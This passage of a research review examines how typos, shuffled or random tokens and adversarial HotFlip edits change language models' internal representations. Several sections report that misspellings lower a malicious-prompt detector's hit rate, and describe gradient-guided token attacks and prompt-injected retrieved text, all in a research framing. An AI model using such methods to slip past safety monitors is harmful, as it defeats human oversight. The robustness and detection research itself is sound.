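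This division of labour is plausible but fairly speculative, because it relies on earlier accounts of what each part of a model does, and the main experiment switched off typo neurons in all layers at once. Switching them off separately in the early, middle and late layers, with and without the surrounding text, would test the idea directly. The idea also doesn't necessarily conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that context matters little. They measured whether the model recovers a single word, while Tsuji and colleagues' task required the model to combine several words into an answer.

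The scoring method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts. Tsuji and colleagues therefore compared 100 definitions that the Gemma models still answered correctly despite the typos with 100 that they got wrong because of them. Correct answers came with more typo neurons about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. In the 9B and 27B models, wrong answers came with more typo neurons in the earliest layers. The neurons in the earliest layers may be a sign of damage and the later ones may contribute to repair, but this is only a correlation from a single run.

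### Typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues scored attention heads by how narrowly they focus. For each token, they calculated how far a head's attention differed from an even spread over all available tokens and divided by the largest possible difference, so equal weights give 0 and putting all the weight on one token gives 1. They then subtracted the higher of the clean and split scores from the typo score, as they had for neurons.

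The largest changes were negative, so the heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely. This fits the idea that the model looks for context around the typo, but it could also mean that a head has lost the token it normally attends to. Tsuji and colleagues found one such case in Gemma 2 9B. They judged that typos damaged a layer 2 head that tracks sentence boundaries, and that this head didn't help repair them. A head in layer 5 seemed to help by linking words with related meanings.

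Switching off the top 1.5% of heads gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 75% with typo heads off and to 80% with random heads off. But in the 27B model, it fell from 95% to 67% with typo heads off and to 33% with random heads off. Random heads should not matter more than heads chosen for their role, so the 22 random heads probably included some that the model needs for any input. In all three Llama models, accuracy was below 20% with either group off. Repeating the random selection many times would give a better baseline. The evidence for specialised typo heads is currently much weaker than the evidence for typo neurons.

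### How far one typo turns a hidden state

David and colleagues measured the size of the disturbance as an angle. They tested three models in the 8-billion-parameter class (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) at four depths each, using 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words. Each typo replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. To measure the angle at the typo itself, they used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so that token positions in the clean and altered prompts still matched.

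At the typo's own position, the hidden state turned by 43° to 56° on average. Its length barely changed, and the angle showed no systematic trend with depth. If both states have length $R$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, they form two equal sides of a triangle. The third side, or chord, is the distance between them:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

A turn of 43° moves the state by 73% of its own length, and a turn of 56° by 94%. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance, the chord, multiplied by the length of the probe's weight vector. The actual change may be much smaller, because only movement along the probe's direction affects the score.

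Most of the disturbance faded within about ten tokens. The table shows the result for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 31, with angles measured at the marker that ends the user's turn. The chords are calculated with the formula.

| Change to the prompt | Distance from the marker | Angle | Chord as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter in a word | 10 tokens | 4.7° | 8% |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 token | 7.9° | 14% |
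| Question mark to slash | 1 token | 26.4° | 46% |
| A different, unrelated prompt | – | 34.6° | 59% |

A typo ten tokens back therefore moves the readout by only about 14% of the 34.6° angle between unrelated prompts. The angles at the typo itself are larger, at 43° to 56°, but they aren't directly comparable with the 34.6°, which is measured between two states for the same end marker, whereas the token at the typo's position has changed. A fair comparison would be the angle produced by putting an unrelated word in the same place.

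Such a comparison would also help explain the decay. Later tokens have their own embeddings and draw on many earlier positions, so the influence of a changed token could fade with distance even if the model has not repaired the typo. If the effect of replacing "swan" with "carpet" faded as quickly as the effect of a typo in "swan", the decay would be evidence of dilution rather than repair.

The lack of a depth trend is also established only for the layers measured. In Llama, the first of these was layer 8, by which point much of the word building is over, and in Gemma the on-site angles came from layers 28 to 41. The state could turn much further in the first few layers and then partly recover without this study detecting it.

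### What the rotation costs a detector

A rotation at the readout position matters most for a monitor that reads only that position, such as David and colleagues' malicious-prompt detector, described earlier. A few typing errors lowered its detection rate by 12 percentage points. The rate for a small neural network reading the same position fell by 12.5 points, so a more flexible classifier didn't help.

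Reading more positions reduced the loss. Detectors that pooled information from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points, and one that averaged the last 16 tokens lost 0.9. Reading a single later position, after a short fixed text, worked almost as well. The original detector's loss came mostly from errors near the end of the message, which affected the one state it used.

David and colleagues misspelt every second word, which left no part of the message undisturbed. Detectors that could weight some positions more than others lost just under 4 points, while a neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8. The models' behavior also changed more here. According to a chat model acting as judge, they still understood the request in most cases, but their replies matched their replies to the clean messages in only 50–76% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of request.

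### Can a model repair a word and leave its hidden state so different?

One of David and colleagues' examples shows both effects. When a prompt asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama-3.1-8B replied that the user probably meant France and answered Paris. Yet the hidden state at the end of the user's turn had moved by 44.2°. The model had identified the intended country and kept enough information about the error to comment on it.

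Because the residual stream is additive, a feedforward network can add the direction for "France" without removing the traces of "Crance". Suppose the clean and misspelt states have the same length and share one component, and the rest of each state is perpendicular to everything in the other. The cosine of the angle between them is then the shared fraction of their squared length, which is 73% at 43° and 56% at 56°. Some of the shared component may be unrelated to the word, since many unrelated hidden states also point in similar directions.

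The tests for repair are also weaker than requiring a small angle between the misspelt word's state and the clean one. Kaplan and colleagues only required the original word's vector to be closer to the misspelt word's state than any other vocabulary entry, which can be true when that state is still far from the clean one. About 60% of their misspelt words failed this test even at the best layer, so an average angle probably mixes repaired and unrepaired words.

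Wei and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the large angles. They found that the cosine similarity for lightly scrambled words was close to 1 by the last layer, while angles of 43° to 56° correspond to only 0.73 to 0.56. The choice of words may explain much of the gap. Long words with a few letters out of order are easy to identify, whereas a keyboard slip that leaves the token count unchanged can turn a short word into a different one. Nobody seems to have measured both kinds of error in the same model at the same layers.

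In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied deleted, replaced and misspelt input in five language models and in small attention-only transformers. Effects associated with repair appeared at the damaged positions in early layers, then gathered at undamaged positions and finally at the output in later layers. The small models showed this pattern even though they had been trained only on clean sequences.

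In those small models, cosine similarity to the clean hidden state predicted well whether repair would succeed. In the full-size language models, linear probes recovered information that this similarity missed. This fits the other evidence that cosine similarity alone is a poor measure of whether a model has understood a misspelt word.

Garg and Beck could also predict failure by probing only the hidden state after the first block, with an average AUC of 0.78. Much of what decides the outcome is therefore detectable before most of the repair takes place, although the probe may partly be identifying prompts that would be hard even without errors.

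## How do random, repeated or shuffled tokens change the geometry of each layer?

A model can often rebuild a misspelled word from its remaining letters, but random tokens and shuffled passages can destroy information that no later layer can recover. Most studies of such noise measure a layer's geometry, meaning how its hidden states are arranged relative to each other, rather than whether a probe can read a label from them. Random tokens seem to change this geometry most in early layers, while shuffling large chunks of text mainly affects deeper ones. But even the direction of the change can depend on which hidden states the researchers include.

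### Three measures of geometry

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states. Let $A$ hold the clean prompt's states at one layer, with one row per token, and let $\tilde{A}$ hold the perturbed prompt's states. After subtracting the mean of each column, CKA is:

$$\text{CKA}(A,\tilde{A}) = \frac{\lVert A^\top \tilde{A}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F \,\lVert \tilde{A}^\top \tilde{A}\rVert_F}$$

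Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both prompts, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Rotating all the perturbed states together doesn't change CKA, but it could make a probe trained on clean states inaccurate.

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions a set of hidden states really varies in. The two-nearest-neighbours method, or TwoNN, finds the distance from each state to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. For $N$ states, the estimate is:

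$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{r_2^i}{r_1^i}$$

The method works because the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. When $d$ is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. If the ratios of second- to first-neighbour distance for three states are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, their natural logarithms are 0.182, 0.405 and 0.693. Dividing the number of states by the sum of the logarithms gives an estimate of 3 / 1.28, or about 2.3. Ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10 would give about 18.

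TwoNN assumes that the points are spread evenly around each state, and noise at very short distances can distort its estimate. GRIDE, a more general method, compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, so researchers can check whether the estimate is stable at larger distances.

Prompt entropy, introduced earlier, measures how evenly a prompt's token vectors spread over perpendicular directions. The version used so far is the limit, as $\alpha$ approaches 1, of a more general formula:

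$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

Each $p_i$ is again the share of the vectors' total squared length along one direction. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

The same states can have high entropy and low intrinsic dimension. For example, states along a single curve that winds through 50 perpendicular directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have high entropy.

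### Six perturbations of the same passages

Chan and colleagues applied six perturbations to 300 Wikipedia passages from the WikiText-2 dataset. They measured the outputs of four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, and studied the layers of the smallest GPT-2 in most detail. One of their output measures, output divergence, counts the edits needed to turn the text generated from the clean prompt into the text generated from the perturbed one, divided by the length of the longer text. It is 0 for identical outputs and at most 1. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a 30% rate:

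| Perturbation | Output divergence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random characters change the output most, but random tokens give the highest NLL, partly because NLL includes the loss on the random tokens themselves. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so no model can average an NLL below about 10.8 on tokens drawn uniformly from it. If 30% of tokens had an NLL of 10.8 and the rest stayed at 3.92, the overall NLL would be about 6.0. The remaining 2.6 points must come from the model predicting the intact tokens less well and assigning the random ones even less probability than a uniform guess would.

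Shuffling had a mild effect partly because Chan and colleagues shuffled only the tokens within one continuous window covering about 30% of the passage. The rest stayed in order, and the hidden states before the window couldn't change because tokens can't attend to later ones. The harm also varied widely between passages, perhaps because a window near the start disturbs more of the text than one near the end. At a 5% rate, the standard deviation of the output divergence (0.145) was larger than its mean (0.111).

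### When CKA compares the wrong tokens

Chan and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar the clean and perturbed states were at each layer after the embeddings. They first removed the five dimensions that varied most in the clean states, because a few extreme dimensions can dominate the score. Similarity generally fell as the perturbation rate rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffling.

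The low scores for characters and typos are hard to interpret because these edits often change the number of tokens, and CKA compares the two prompts row by row. A small example shows how much this misalignment can matter. Suppose each of four tokens has a hidden state of one number, and an edit adds a token at the start without changing the other states. Cutting the text back to four tokens removes the last original token.

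| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One token added | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first three clean states reappear one row later. But the products of the paired numbers are −1, 1, −1 and 1, which sum to 0, so CKA is 0. This score wrongly suggests that the perturbation destroyed the representation rather than just moving it.

Chan and colleagues therefore attribute the scores for character, typo, word and synonym perturbations partly to real change and partly to misalignment. Random token substitution avoids misalignment because it replaces one token with one token. Shuffling also keeps the number of tokens the same, but a row-by-row comparison still pairs different tokens inside the shuffled window unless the researchers first restore the original order.

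### Dimension and output damage can diverge

TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension without pairing clean and perturbed tokens, so misalignment affects it less. At higher perturbation rates, random tokens raised the intrinsic dimension of GPT-2's hidden states most, while character perturbations and typos lowered it in the early layers. This is probably because the tokenizer breaks misspelt text into short pieces. Many positions then hold the same few pieces, so their early hidden states may cluster together. But in the Qwen2.5 models, character perturbations and typos were associated with larger increases in the early layers, so the decrease doesn't hold across model families.

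Random tokens changed intrinsic dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but at a 30% rate they raised NLL by 0.86 less in GPT-2, after adjusting for the families' different scores on clean text. The families use different tokenizers, so their NLL values aren't strictly comparable, but the result doesn't support using intrinsic dimension as a measure of harm to predictions.

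Chan and colleagues also checked how the perturbations affected different kinds of attention head in GPT-2. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads that did this more strongly tended to spread their attention more widely under all six perturbations, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.61. This makes sense because noise breaks up the repeated sequences that these heads rely on. Under shuffling, heads that normally attend to the previous token showed the opposite tendency, with a correlation of −0.67. These correlations pool all 144 heads, and the pattern varied considerably between layers.

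### Repeated tokens and random tokens

In *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), Skean, Arefin and colleagues used more extreme inputs to study prompt entropy in Pythia-410M. They replaced a growing share of the tokens in 1,000 WikiText prompts, either with one fixed token from the same prompt or with random tokens from the vocabulary. In a third test, they generated prompts of different lengths made entirely of random tokens.

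Repetition lowered entropy in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the repeated pattern and compressing it, but some of the reduction must already be in the input. A prompt of 100 tokens whose embeddings are all perpendicular and equally long has 100 effective directions. If half the tokens become the same token, that number falls to about 14 before any layer has run. Measuring how much compression the model adds would require comparing each layer's entropy with that of the embeddings.

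Random tokens raised entropy, mainly in the first layers. Random tokens rarely repeat, unlike the common words and punctuation in ordinary text, so this increase may also come largely from the embeddings. Skean and colleagues add in a later paper, *Layer by Layer*, that deeper layers appear more robust to random tokens.

This robustness seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Labiosa and colleagues that the difference between clean and noisy hidden states grew with depth in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Both results can be true because entropy measures only how widely one prompt's states are spread, and states that represent entirely different content could have the same entropy. Normal entropy in the deeper layers is therefore not evidence that the model has recovered the original meaning.

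In the third test, raw entropy rose with prompt length, as expected, because more tokens can occupy more directions. Perturbations that add tokens can therefore raise raw entropy just by lengthening the prompt. Length-adjusted entropy also grew, but more slowly than the number of tokens.

### Shuffling larger chunks affects deeper layers

In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) studied the layers of BERT and similar models by shuffling input sentences in chunks of one to seven words. Shuffling single words destroys nearly all local context, while shuffling seven-word chunks keeps most neighbouring words together.

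They avoided the misalignment problem by putting the hidden states back in the original word order before comparing them:

$$D_l = \frac{\lVert Z_l - P^{-1}\tilde{Z}_l \rVert_F}{\sqrt{Td}}$$

Here $Z_l$ and $\tilde{Z}_l$ contain the standardised hidden states of the original and shuffled sentences at layer $l$, $T$ is the number of words, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $P$ describes the shuffle. The state for "swan" in one sentence is therefore compared with the state for "swan" in the other, wherever the word has moved. A value near $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, means the two sentences' states are as different as unrelated ones.

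Shuffling single words distorted BERT's states from the early layers onwards, but shuffling larger chunks barely changed them until the deeper layers. A similar number of words changed position in each case, so the changes in position alone can't explain the difference. In untrained models, the distortion was the same at every layer. BERT therefore seems to have learned to use short-range context in early layers and longer-range context in later ones.

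Grammar mattered as well as distance. In "the young swan follows its mother", swapping "young" and "swan" stays within one phrase, while swapping "swan" and "follows" crosses the boundary between two. Alleman and colleagues found that swaps caused more distortion the more phrase boundaries they crossed. This effect was stronger in deeper layers and remained after they accounted for how often the two words occur together.

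They also took probes trained on clean text and tested them on sentences with two adjacent words swapped. Greater distortion had little relation to how well the probes identified parts of speech, but the probes consistently reconstructed the whole sentence's grammatical structure less accurately as distortion increased. The swaps therefore damaged complex information more than simple information, at least as far as these probes could detect.

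This is reasonable evidence for a limited version of the claim about depth, that larger structures depend more on deeper layers. But BERT's attention runs in both directions, and Skean and colleagues found that its prompt entropy stays high across the layers instead of dipping as it does in decoder-only models, so we can't assume that the same layers matter in GPT-style models.

### Does shuffling lower or raise the intrinsic dimension?

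Two studies of decoder-only models found opposite effects of shuffling. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) examined five 32-layer models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They sampled 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections. They kept only the last token's hidden state for each sequence and estimated the dimension of these states with GRIDE.

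The dimension was in the tens, although each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, the dimension peaked in a range of layers that started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Probes for grammar and meaning did poorly before the peak and fairly well once it began. Cheng and colleagues argue that the models first form an abstract representation of the text during the peak.

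When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the text collections before sampling the sequences, the dimension stayed low at every layer. If noise simply delayed processing, the peak in dimension should have appeared at a later layer, but it was missing or much smaller. However, shuffling may have left nothing for the model to turn into an abstract representation, so a milder perturbation could still cause a delay.

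*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) used four of the same five models, but estimated the dimension separately for each prompt from the hidden states of all its 1,024 tokens. They cut the prompts into blocks, ranging from 256 tokens down to one, and shuffled the blocks. The dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers, but the peak was higher for smaller blocks.

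| | Cheng and colleagues | Viswanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States in each estimate | Last tokens of 10,000 short texts | All 1,024 tokens of one text |
| Peak for ordinary text | Early to middle layers in most models | Early to middle layers |
| Effect of shuffling | Much lower or no peak | Higher peak |

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the conflict to the use of last tokens from many texts. The last token's state probably varies more across ordinary texts than across shuffled ones because it can reflect many different situations and grammatical structures, while the preceding words in a shuffled text don't combine into a coherent meaning. Within one ordinary text, the tokens share a topic and constrain each other. Shuffling weakens these connections, so their states can vary more independently.

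Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the dimension of a prompt correlates strongly with how badly the model predicts its tokens, even in the early layers. The higher peak may therefore be a general effect of unpredictable text. This would fit the GPT-2 results for random tokens, which had the highest NLL and the largest increase in dimension. But it doesn't fit the results for random characters, which raised NLL sharply but lowered the dimension in early layers.

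### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Intrinsic dimension and entropy don't show which concepts a layer represents. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder for this, which is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$, which is zero if the feature is absent, and $b$ is a constant. One feature might activate on text about birds and another on questions. The network learns the features by minimising:

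$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed state $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero. A higher $\lambda$ makes the network use fewer features but increases the error.

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, trained a separate sparse autoencoder on ordinary text for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160m. Each has 24,576 possible features for a hidden state of 768 numbers. They then shuffled text in chunks of 1, 2, 6, 10 or 30 words and counted the average number of features active at once. The table shows half of the layers:

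| Layer | Intact | 30-word chunks | 6-word chunks | 2-word chunks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| 7 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

Shuffling single words added 81 active features at layer 9, the largest increase at any layer. Suresh and colleagues describe this as an effect in the middle layers, but layer 9 is three-quarters of the way through the model. The proportional increase was larger at layer 11, where the count rose by a factor of 2.7, than at layer 9, where it rose by a factor of 2.2. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so counts from different layers aren't strictly comparable.

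In the table, shuffling larger chunks also seems to take effect at deeper layers, as it did in BERT. At layer 5, shuffling single words added about nine features and shuffling pairs added about three, but six-word chunks added none. Six-word chunks had a clear effect by layer 7, while 30-word chunks had only a small one even at layer 9. These comparisons are between chunk sizes within the same layer, so they don't depend on the autoencoders being comparable across layers. How deep the effect starts therefore seems to depend on how much context the shuffling breaks.

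### Extra concepts or a poor fit?

Suresh and colleagues conclude that models impose familiar concepts on text that lacks structure. The autoencoder could also cause the increase. It learned to represent hidden states from ordinary text with few features, and shuffled text may produce states that it can only approximate by combining many. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that, on inputs unlike the autoencoders' training data, probes using sparse autoencoder features did substantially worse than probes using the hidden states directly.

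The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down hidden states, not as the model's true list of concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features, which depend on the random start, are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. If the additional features on shuffled text are mostly unstable, they are weaker evidence that the model has found extra concepts.

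Experiments with images give some support to the idea of imposed concepts. Suresh and colleagues gave the vision model CLIP 1.3 million images of pure noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. When they showed the model ordinary photographs, many of the autoencoders' features responded to a single kind of object, such as sharks or bookshelves. Adding some of these features to the hidden states of other photographs changed the model's label to the matching object. These features therefore correspond to directions that the model uses. But a trained model may have meaningful directions throughout its hidden states, whatever the input, so testing random directions in the same way would be a useful baseline.

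Shuffling the images added far fewer features than shuffling text did. The largest increase was at layer 6, where shuffling added 38 features to the roughly 966 already active, a rise of only 4%. The large effect appears only in text, although Suresh and colleagues present the two results as the same pattern.

### The link to hallucination

Suresh and colleagues tested whether active features predict invented content. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model with 18 layers, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 to 1 by how much of it the article didn't support. The researchers then used linear regression to predict this score from the features active while Gemma processed the article.

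Features from layer 11 predicted the scores best, explaining 27% of the variation. They also correctly classified summaries as above or below the median score 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Features from layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance. However, some articles may be harder to summarise because of their topic or length, and the features could be detecting this. As with probes, comparing the results with those of a classifier trained only on the text would show how much the hidden states add.

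Suresh and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination by switching off the ten most predictive of the 16,384 features at layer 11. For the quarter of summaries with the highest scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one example, the original summary gave a completion date for a review of residential care in Wales, though the article didn't mention one. The new summary left the date out.

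This suggests that the features affect the output, but the choice of summaries probably exaggerates the benefit. The 252 summaries started with the highest scores, so almost any change that made the model write new ones would probably lower the average. Switching off ten random features for the same articles would show how much of the reduction is specific to the chosen features.

The summarisation experiment also doesn't directly connect shuffling to hallucination. Its articles were intact, and its regression used which features were active and how strongly, rather than how many were active. The closest test used images, where the number of active features at layer 6 predicted whether CLIP would mislabel an image. The AUC was 0.65 for ordinary images and 0.61 for shuffled ones, which is better than chance but too weak to explain most errors.

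### Does noise remove concepts or add unwarranted ones?

At layer 9 of Pythia-160m, noise raised the number of active features from about 68 to 149, but the count alone can't establish whether noise only added concepts or also replaced some. The model could have kept all 68 original features and added 81, or lost all 68 and activated 149 others.

Shuffling probably removes information from the representations and also adds concepts that the input doesn't warrant. The BERT probes recovered less information about sentence structure when words changed places, and the high-dimensional phase largely disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled their texts. Both results suggest a loss of information. The evidence for added concepts is weaker because it depends on autoencoders trained only on ordinary text.

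Researchers could separate the two effects by matching each shuffled word with the same word in the original text, as Alleman and colleagues did, and sorting the features into those kept, lost and added. They would need to repeat this with several autoencoders and measure each one's reconstruction error on the shuffled states. If the error rises sharply, many of the added features may be approximations of unfamiliar states. If it stays low and the same features appear in every autoencoder, switching them off would show whether they affect the model's output.

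## Do adversarially chosen edits change the layers differently from random edits?

Adversarial edits disrupt GPT-2's hidden states more than random edits in the same places, but it isn't clear whether a larger number of random edits would have the same effect. The direct evidence about hidden states comes from the smallest GPT-2 at a single edit rate. Studies of larger models lack a matched random control.

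### Same positions, different tokens

The damage an edit does depends partly on its position. If adversarial edits were made at different positions from the random edits, or to more tokens, we couldn't tell how much of the damage came from the choice of replacement tokens.

Chan and colleagues used the same randomly chosen positions for the attack and its random control, and varied only the replacements. In a passage of 128 tokens, a 30% rate allows at most 38 edits. If the attack finds no harmful replacement for a token, both versions keep the original. Each edit replaces one token with exactly one other, so CKA compares matching positions.

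The attack is a version of HotFlip. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed the original to fool a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap without running the model on each. If the current token has embedding $e_x$ and a candidate has embedding $e_t$, the estimated change in the loss is:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_t - e_x)^\top \nabla_{e_x} L$$

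The gradient $\nabla_{e_x} L$ measures how quickly the loss rises as each number in the embedding increases. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, 2). Switching to a token at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimated increase in loss is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. Switching to a token at (3, 0) gives an estimate of only 1.0.

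This estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Chan and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist 50 candidates for each position. They then test each candidate and keep the one that gives the highest NLL, if that is higher than the NLL with the original token. Testing all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at 38 positions would take about 1.9 million runs, while testing the shortlists takes 1,900.

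Much of the attack's strength seems to come from the direct tests. When the shortlist held only the gradient's top choice, GPT-2's mean NLL at the 30% rate was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates it was 11.65. Part of the gap between 1 and 100 candidates may arise because a single candidate often fails to raise the NLL, which leaves more tokens unedited. Testing 50 random tokens at each position and keeping the most harmful one would show how much the gradient adds to trial and error.

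### More damage in all six models

The attack raised NLL more than the random control in every model and at both rates:

| Model | Random, 5% | Adversarial, 5% | Random, 30% | Adversarial, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
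| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

At the 5% rate, the attack added 0.53 to 0.65 to the NLL in every model. At 30%, it added 1.5 to 2.5 in the GPT-2 models but only about 1.2 in the Qwen2.5 models. The smallest GPT-2's NLL ended slightly above 10.8, the value it would get by treating all tokens as equally likely.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the attack is designed to raise NLL. It can do so partly by choosing tokens that are themselves improbable. Output divergence, which measures how much the generated text changes, is a more independent test. In the smallest GPT-2 at a 30% rate, it was 0.64 for the attack and 0.57 for random tokens. Across all models and rates, divergence was 0.03 to 0.08 higher for the attack than for random tokens, so the attack does some extra harm even by this measure.

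In the smallest GPT-2, at a 30% edit rate, adversarial edits lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension more than matched random edits did. Given the matched design, the choice of tokens most likely caused both differences. But this comparison of internal representations covers only one 12-layer model and one edit rate, and neither measure shows whether a concept became readable at a deeper layer.

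A disturbance can grow with depth even without an attack. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in film reviews with their closest neighbours in BERT's embedding table, and studied the swaps that moved the embeddings least. Even these swaps produced differences that grew through the layers, except at the last one. Replacing rarer words also shifted the embeddings more, which is another reason to make the adversarial and random edits at the same positions, so that both replace the same words.

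### Sparse autoencoder features in larger models

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced or added one token in a short prompt, then checked which features of a sparse autoencoder stayed active. If 25 of a prompt's 100 strongest features are still among the 100 strongest after the edit, the overlap is 25%.

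Optimised edits reduced feature overlap to roughly 20–30%. Replacing a word with a synonym left an average overlap of 66–73%, so even harmless rewording changes many features. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation, because an optimised token, unlike a synonym, can change the meaning. A random token in the same position would be a better control.

After the optimised edits, linear probes on the models' hidden states could still detect broad concepts, such as whether a prompt was harmful or had a positive sentiment. Their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits don't substantially alter the model's internal representations, but this goes further than their evidence, because a probe measures one direction out of thousands and a prompt that has lost one word in fifteen is usually still about the same thing. The result shows that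 a sparse autoencoder can give a very different list of features even when the main concept is still easy to detect in the hidden state.

Some features may drop off the list because of the autoencoder's cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. In one example, a paraphrase moved a feature from 128th place to 134th, just past the cut-off. The cut-off probably can't explain most of the loss that Li and colleagues found. In one of their examples, only two of the five strongest features stayed in the top five, and features that strong should be far from the cut-off.

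Li and colleagues also repeated their attacks at several depths in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Edits meant only to disrupt the original features were more effective in deeper layers. Edits meant to imitate an unrelated prompt overlapped less with it in deeper layers, but the two prompts also had less in common there before the edits. Without random edits at the same depths, we can't tell whether either trend is specific to attacks.

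Larger models also show early differences when the text they retrieve contains hidden instructions. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied this in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They used persistent homology, which links hidden states within a certain distance of each other and tracks how clusters merge and loops form as that distance grows. In most models and layers, the last-token states of the altered prompts were more spread out and formed fewer but longer-lasting loops.

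In Mistral-7B, these measurements separated clean from altered prompts perfectly at every layer tested, including the first. But each classified example summarised 4,096 prompts, which makes perfect accuracy much easier to achieve than with single prompts. The hidden instructions also add content, so the difference in early layers could reflect what the text is about rather than its adversarial purpose. Fay and colleagues didn't include random edits that could distinguish between these explanations.

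Prompts written to defeat safety training also produce layer-specific patterns in GPT-J and Mamba2, according to preliminary results in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*.

### Extreme noise or a different kind of change?

Comparing HotFlip attacks with random edits that do equal damage tests whether the two change the layers in the same way. This is more informative than asking whether an attack could arise by chance, since random substitution could in principle produce any prompt that HotFlip produces.

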